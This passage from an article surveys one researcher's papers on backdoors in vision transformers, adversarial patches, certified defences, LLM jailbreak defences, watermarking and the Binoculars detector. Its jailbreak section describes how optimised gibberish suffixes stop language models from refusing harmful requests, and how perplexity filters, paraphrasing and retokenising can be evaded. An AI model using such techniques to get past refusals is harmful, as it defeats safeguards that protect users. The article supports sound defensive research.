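| VGG16 (convolutional) | 55.0% | 49.0% | 71.6% | 59.0% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 34.8% | 37.2% | 73.9% | 63.5% |
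| ViT-Base (transformer) | 61.4% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 76.9% |
| CaiT (transformer) | 83.9% | 31.0% | 85.3% | 74.2% |

For ViT-Base this is a good trade-off. Blocking also raised the share of attacked images that the network classified correctly from 21.4% to 66%. When the team covered parts of the training images in the same way, attack success fell further, to 12.6%. For CaiT, the defence lowered clean accuracy by 11 points, which is hard to reconcile with the "minimal drop" that Subramanya and colleagues describe.

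The maps for transformers and convolutional networks came from different tools, which could have caused the difference. This is less likely because none of the three tools the team tried on ResNet-18 made the defence work. The defence works best when the square is the size of the trigger, but nearly all the sizes tested, from 10 to 70 pixels wide, helped.

The published version, *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues, 2024), adds more attacks and networks. Averaged over three attacks, CaiT did slightly worse than the standard vision transformer (59.9% attack success against 57.6%), although the abstract calls the standard transformer the least robust design. ResMLP, which has no attention, was the most robust, at 26.0%. To test whether attention was responsible, the team replaced it in a small transformer with the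 simpler layers from ResMLP and trained the network from scratch. Average attack success fell from 50.9% to 37.4%, and accuracy fell from 78.2% to 72.7%. This is fairly good evidence that attention makes a network easier to backdoor, though a network that learns less in general may also learn backdoors less well.

One of the added attacks, WaNet, slightly warps the whole image, so a black square cannot cover its trigger. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) studied the internals of backdoored transformers and found that such spread-out triggers work differently from fixed patches. Using a known trigger, they found a direction in the network's internal activity that represents it. They could strengthen or weaken the backdoor by changing the activity or the weights along that direction. They also propose a way to detect the stealthier backdoors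 from the weights alone. Pin-Yu Chen, who sat on Saha's dissertation committee, is a co-author.

### Patches that need no poisoned data

Two of Saha's papers deal with patches used in evasion attacks, which target a finished model. *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (Saha, Subramanya and colleagues, 2019) examines YOLOv2, a fast program for locating objects in pictures. YOLOv2 processes the whole scene at once, so an object's surroundings affect whether the program finds it. The team put a patch covering less than 6% of the picture in the top-left corner, away from the objects under attack, and optimised it to hide one kind of object. The detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score, fell from 76.0% to 55.4%. Plain white patches and random noise did not have this effect. One patch per category, reused on new pictures, worked about as well as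 the optimised patches made for individual pictures.

The defence trains the detector to rely less on context by penalising any influence on a detection from outside the box around the object. Saha and colleagues found this more effective than the other defences they tried, including training on pictures with objects pasted into unrelated scenes. Simply limiting the area of the picture that feeds into the later layers made the detector much less accurate on ordinary images.

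A defence like this may still fail against a patch that nobody has tried. A certified defence comes with a proof that no single square patch up to a stated size can change the model's answer on a certified image. This holds wherever the attacker puts the patch and whatever is on it, even if the attacker knows everything about the model and the defence. The proof doesn't cover larger patches or several patches at once. Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that have this guarantee.

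In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) improved PatchCleanser, an existing certified defence. PatchCleanser uses a set of masks arranged so that at least one completely covers any patch of the stated size. It certifies an image if the classifier gives the right answer under every pair of masks. If an attacker adds a patch to a certified image, one mask hides it, and the classifier then gives the right answer whichever second mask is added. PatchCleanser uses this agreement to identify the correct answer.

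More images can be certified if the classifier still labels them correctly when parts are masked. PatchCleanser's developers had trained the classifier on images with randomly placed masks, while Saha and colleagues trained it on the masks that worsened its predictions most. Checking all 666 distinct combinations from a set of 36 masks would take too long for every training image. Their method, Greedy Cutout, needs only 26 checks because it finds the most harmful first mask and then the most harmful second one, starting with large masks and moving to smaller ones. With a ViT-Base classifier on ImageNet and patches covering up to 3% of the image, certified accuracy rose from 58.1% to 62.3%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 83.1% to 82.0%.

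The proof doesn't depend on why a patch fools the classifier, so in principle it should also cover a backdoor trigger of the same size, though the team did not test this.

The paper gives Saha's affiliation as College Park, but according to a footnote, Saha and the joint first author, Shuhua Yu of Carnegie Mellon University, did the work as interns at the Bosch Center for AI in Pittsburgh.

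## What did the postdoctoral work find about language model security?

At College Park, Saha joined a group that was testing whether defences from computer vision would also protect language models. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tried three kinds of defence: detecting an attack, altering the prompt to disrupt it, and training the model to resist it. They wanted to know how well standard methods would work, and invented no new ones. Saha was a middle author on this paper and those discussed below, and the results are the work of the whole teams.

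### Three defences against jailbreaks

The attacks in the study came from a program that Zou and others published in 2023. It searches for a string of text, usually one that looks like gibberish, that stops the model from refusing a harmful request when added to it. On five open models with six or seven billion parameters, the attack's success rate ranged from 4% to 96%. The team counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no phrases from a list of refusals, such as "I'm sorry", so a useless reply could count as a success.

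The first defence uses the gibberish as a clue. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and estimates how probable each token is given the ones before it. Garbled text contains many improbable tokens and so has high perplexity. The filter lets a prompt of n tokens through only if

−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) < T

where p is the model's estimate and T is a threshold. Jain and colleagues set T at the highest value for any plain harmful request in their test set, so the filter reacts to the garbled string and ignores the topic. A second version of the filter checks the prompt in chunks of ten tokens. The first version missed 1% of the attacks on one model and caught everything else, and the second caught every attack.

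Both versions also raised false alarms. The first flagged an average of 6% of ordinary instructions and the second 9%, and the second's worst rate was 16%, on a model called Guanaco. The team considered rejecting one harmless prompt in ten untenable. They suggested passing flagged prompts to another defence, or using the flags to help identify malicious users.

Paraphrasing could serve as another defence. A second model, in this case ChatGPT, rewrites the prompt before the protected model receives it. The rewrite usually keeps the request but drops the gibberish, so the protected model refuses as it normally would. Retokenising is a milder change that keeps the text but randomly splits it into smaller tokens, so that "studying" might become "study" and "ing". The team hoped this would break up the combinations of tokens on which an attack depends.

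The table shows results for the two models the attack program used in its search. The win rate is the share of answers that an automated judge preferred to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Defence | Attack success, Vicuna | Attack success, Guanaco | Cost (Vicuna, Guanaco) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 96% | none |
| Perplexity filter, first version | 0% | 0% | flags 11% and 6% of harmless prompts |
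| Paraphrasing | 5% | 33% | answer quality falls by about 10% and 15% |
| Retokenising | 52% | 52% | win rate falls from 54% to 48%, and from 53% to 49% |
| Harmful request with no attack | 5% | 31% | not applicable |

Paraphrasing reduced the attack's success rate on both models almost to the rate at which they answered harmful requests without an attack. It could not do more than that, because it relies on the protected model to refuse. Alpaca, a third model, answered 95% of harmful requests even without an attack, and the attack still succeeded 88% of the time with paraphrasing. The small improvement came from ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing and sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful prompt. Jain and colleagues also showed that an attacker with full access to the paraphrasing model can defeat this defence.

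As a side effect, retokenising, which splits up tokens, raised the share of plain harmful requests that Vicuna answered from 6% to 11%. The team concluded that models trained to refuse harmful requests in their usual form are worse at refusing them in an unusual form.

Adversarial training, which the team describes as the strongest known defence for image classifiers, gave almost no protection in the form they tested. It usually involves generating new attacks at every training step, but a single automated attack on a language model can take hours on several graphics cards. The team instead mixed attacks written by people into the training data, with refusals as the correct answers. The automated attack still succeeded 95% to 96% of the time. When the team also trained the model away from harmful answers, it ended up repeating a single token. Because the team didn't have the computing resources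 to run full adversarial training, these results are weak evidence of how well it would work.

### Why text might be easier to defend

In computer vision, researchers had broken nearly every filter and preprocessing defence once they designed attacks with the defence in mind. Jain and colleagues argued that text might be different. An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount, so they can use the network's gradient to improve the attack, and one gradient computation can be enough. A token can only be swapped for another token, so an attacker has to search through thousands of candidates. The team estimated that this takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacking an image model.

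A defence that gives the attacker a second goal makes this search harder still. To pass the perplexity filter, an attack string must also read like ordinary text. The 2023 program could rarely find strings that did both. As the team put more weight on low perplexity, attack success fell below the rate for harmful requests with no attack added. The filter still missed some attack strings. One variant of the attack, which succeeded 52% of the time without a filter, passed the ten-token check 32% of the time.

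Jain and colleagues therefore proposed limiting how much computation an attacker may use, counted in model evaluations. Their own experiments allowed 513,000. Vision researchers usually limit how much an attacker may change an image, so that people won't notice the change, but nobody inspects most prompts to a chatbot, so an attacker there has no reason to be subtle. On this view, a defence has value if it makes attacks require much more computation, even if a determined attacker could eventually break it.

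They also thought researchers should worry less about attackers who can see every part of a system, because companies keep their models and filters secret, and someone who has a model's weights can train the refusals away. This is a reasonable point about commercial chatbots, but it makes security depend partly on secrecy. The team acknowledged the argument's other weakness, that a better search program would put language models back in the same position as image models.

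*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks, and that researchers had not tested most of these defences against such attacks. Perplexity filtering and paraphrasing remain standard points of reference, and *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) lists both among the proposed defences.

### Watermarks and rewritten text

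The group's other main security topic was how to tell machine-written text from human writing. One approach is to have the model mark its own output. Kirchenbauer, Geiping, Goldstein and three others proposed such a watermark in early 2023. Saha joined them for a follow-up, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether the watermark survives when people or other models rewrite the text.

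Before the model picks each token, the watermarking program slightly raises the scores of a "green list", a quarter of the vocabulary selected by a random number generator. The previous token sets the generator's starting point, so the list changes at every step, but anyone who knows the rule can reconstruct it later without access to the model. Watermarked text contains more green tokens than the roughly 25% expected in unmarked text.

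To test a text of T tokens, the detector counts the green ones, s, and computes

z = (s − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

where γ is the green share of the vocabulary, here 0.25. Take a text of 200 tokens. Chance alone would make about 50 of them green, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or 6.1. If 90 are green, z is 40 / 6.1, or about 6.5, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion texts.

If someone rewrites the text and only 65 of the 200 tokens are green, z is about 2.4. Roughly one unmarked text in a hundred would score that high, so the evidence is too weak to accuse anyone. But if the rewritten text runs to 800 tokens with the same share of green ones, 260 are green where chance predicts 200, and z rises to 4.9. A weak mark can thus give strong evidence in a long text. If the share of green tokens above chance is halved, the detector needs four times as much text to reach the same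 z.

This is why Kirchenbauer and colleagues report their results by length. They measured detection by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For unaltered text, the AUC was above 0.999 at both 200 and 600 tokens. When GPT-3.5 or Dipper, a paraphrasing model, rewrote the text, the AUC stayed above 0.85 for texts of about 200 tokens and above 0.9 for originals of about 600. GPT-3.5 tended to summarise longer texts, cutting 600 tokens to about 300, which left less evidence for detection.

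People were better at removing the watermark. The team asked 14 graduate students to rewrite passages to defeat the detector while keeping the meaning and length, and offered $100 gift certificates for the best rewrites. On average, the detector still detected the watermark in their rewrites after about 800 tokens, at a threshold that would wrongly flag one unmarked text in 100,000. Some of the watermark survived because people reuse phrases and long words when they rewrite, and each reused run of tokens carries part of it.

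Eight hundred tokens is around 600 words, so the result covers essays and articles but is little help with product reviews or social media posts. Harms from these shorter texts were among the team's reasons for watermarking.

The team also pasted watermarked passages into longer human-written documents. The surrounding text dilutes the count, so they added a detector that searches for the stretch with the highest z-score. For a 600-token document that was one-quarter watermarked text, the paper's introduction gives an AUC above 0.95, while the main results give one below 0.85, probably for different versions of the test. Watermarking beat the alternatives in this setting, including a database of everything the model has generated, but the database did as well or better on paraphrased text.

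A watermark only works if the company running the model adds it. For this reason, Perrone and Romano (2026) left watermarks out of *ARB*, a benchmark for text detectors. Independent tests from 2025 and 2026 of the group's watermark are hard to find, and researchers were still debating whether to use such marks at all. *SoK* (2025), a review, is subtitled "Are Watermarks in LLMs Ready for Deployment?", and *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) also focuses on deployment. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had themselves warned that a motivated attacker can break the mark, and that in a classroom the harm of a false accusation outweighs the small benefit of a correct one.

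### Binoculars

Binoculars detects machine-written text without help from the company running the model. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, started from the observation that text written by one language model is predictable to others. Low perplexity is therefore a sign of machine writing, but an unreliable one, because the detector doesn't have access to the prompt. In the team's example, ChatGPT is asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer contains such odd combinations of words that its perplexity is high, and a simple detector would mistake it for human writing.

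The solution is to ask how surprising the text is compared with what a machine would have written at the same points. Binoculars uses two closely related models, M₁ and M₂, and computes

B = log-perplexity of the text under M₁ / log cross-perplexity of M₁ and M₂

The top of the fraction measures how improbable the actual tokens are under M₁. The bottom, the cross-perplexity, measures how much the two models' next-token predictions for the same text disagree or spread over many options. If the subject is strange, both numbers go up and the ratio stays about the same. Human writers tend to depart from M₁'s predictions more than M₂ does, which raises the ratio. Scores for human text average around 1, and the detector flags anything below about 0.9. The capybara text scored 0.73.

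Using two versions of Falcon, an open model with seven billion parameters, Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT's news stories, creative writing and student essays, with a false positive rate of 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000. It was not trained on ChatGPT's output. On a separate collection of texts, with a fixed threshold, it detected 92% of GPT-3 texts and 90% of GPT-4 texts. It also correctly classified 99.67% of essays by non-native English speakers, whose writing several commercial detectors had often misclassified as machine-generated.

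Hans and colleagues also reported that Binoculars missed most machine-written text in languages that Falcon handles poorly, such as Urdu. It flagged three of eleven famous texts, including the US Constitution, as machine-written because language models have nearly memorized them. The team did not test deliberate attempts to evade detection.

Other researchers have since tested Binoculars on a much wider range of writing. *Echoes of Automation* (2025), a study of AI use in the news, first checked it on about 17,000 *Washington Post* articles from 2012 to 2017. *Gen-Review* (2025) applied it to peer reviews. Perrone and Romano tested it on matched versions of 1,800 texts. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) ran it on English pages from a sample of 5.1 million web pages.

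| Text | Share that Binoculars flagged as AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper articles, 2012–2017 | 0.04% | *Echoes of Automation* |
| English-only web pages from before 2022 | 3.0% | Visokay and colleagues |
| AI-written peer reviews | 100% | *Gen-Review* |
| AI-written text | 93.5% | Perrone and Romano |
| AI-written text, rewritten by the same AI | 83.0% | Perrone and Romano |
| Human text, rewritten by AI | 15.1% | Perrone and Romano |
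| AI-written text from an older benchmark | 73% | Visokay and colleagues |
| Text that people wrote together with AI | 34% | Visokay and colleagues |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the researchers used different thresholds. Still, Binoculars is clearly good at catching text that a model wrote entirely, and poor at catching text that a person and a model both contributed to. Whether the second result is a failure depends on what the detector is used for. A teacher may not mind a student polishing an essay with AI, but someone measuring how much AI has changed the web would want to count AI-polished text.

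Visokay and colleagues set Binoculars to flag 1% of human text in a benchmark, but its false positive rate was three times that on real web pages from before 2022. The rate was 6.9% for the shortest pages and 1.3% for the longest, and it was above average for .gov and .edu pages. The team therefore combined Binoculars with a second detector and corrected statistically for the errors of both. They estimated that about 24% of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. This kind of statistical correction works for a population of pages, but it can't make a verdict on a single text reliable. *Gen-Review* also advises caution with peer reviews, since Binoculars flagged some that people had submitted and nobody could establish who or what had written them.

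Detector performance also varies with writing style. In *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025), Binoculars had the highest AUC in a comparison of detectors but came last in an analysis of Reddit writing styles because its results were so unstable.

Binoculars had its worst result in the most recent study. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) had AI models rewrite passages by US federal agencies in stereotypical chatbot prose. On 38 passages rewritten by 2026 models, Binoculars had an AUC of 0.37, which is worse than guessing and means that it usually scored the machine versions as more human than the originals. Fast-DetectGPT, a similar detector, did about as badly (0.39). Jev, a newer general-purpose model that the team simply asked who had written the text, reached 0.94 on the full set of 92 passages. Wang and colleagues don't know the cause of the low scores. The set is small, and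 the task was a harder version of one on which Perrone and Romano had already found Binoculars weak, because the source text was human and the instructions pushed the style to an extreme. In a pilot with 30 texts, including AI-written essays, emails and articles, Binoculars did about as well as Jev (0.80 against 0.78).

In the same study, Binoculars' official threshold flagged almost none of the team's AI-written development text. Anyone using Binoculars in 2026 would need to set a new threshold based on text like their own, and it would probably still miss most human writing that a model has reworked.

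### Passphrases and other work

In one of the remaining language model papers, Li and colleagues had language models write passphrases that are easier to remember than random ones. They measured each passphrase's security by its entropy, which reflects how many possibilities an attacker would have to try. Each extra bit of entropy doubles that number. To raise the entropy, they put examples in the prompt and changed how the program chooses among the model's likely next words. They also ran user studies to see whether people would adopt the passphrases.

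Two other papers are not about security. *Bring Your Own Data!* (2023) proposes a way to evaluate language models without labelled test questions. The jailbreak study drew on its finding that unusual token splits hardly affect the output of LLaMA, Meta's open model, which suggested that retokenising could be a defence that does little harm to normal output. *NEFTune* (2024) improves instruction-following by adding random noise to the numbers that represent each token during fine-tuning. Guided Diffusion Poisoning, also from the College Park years, is about the security of image models.
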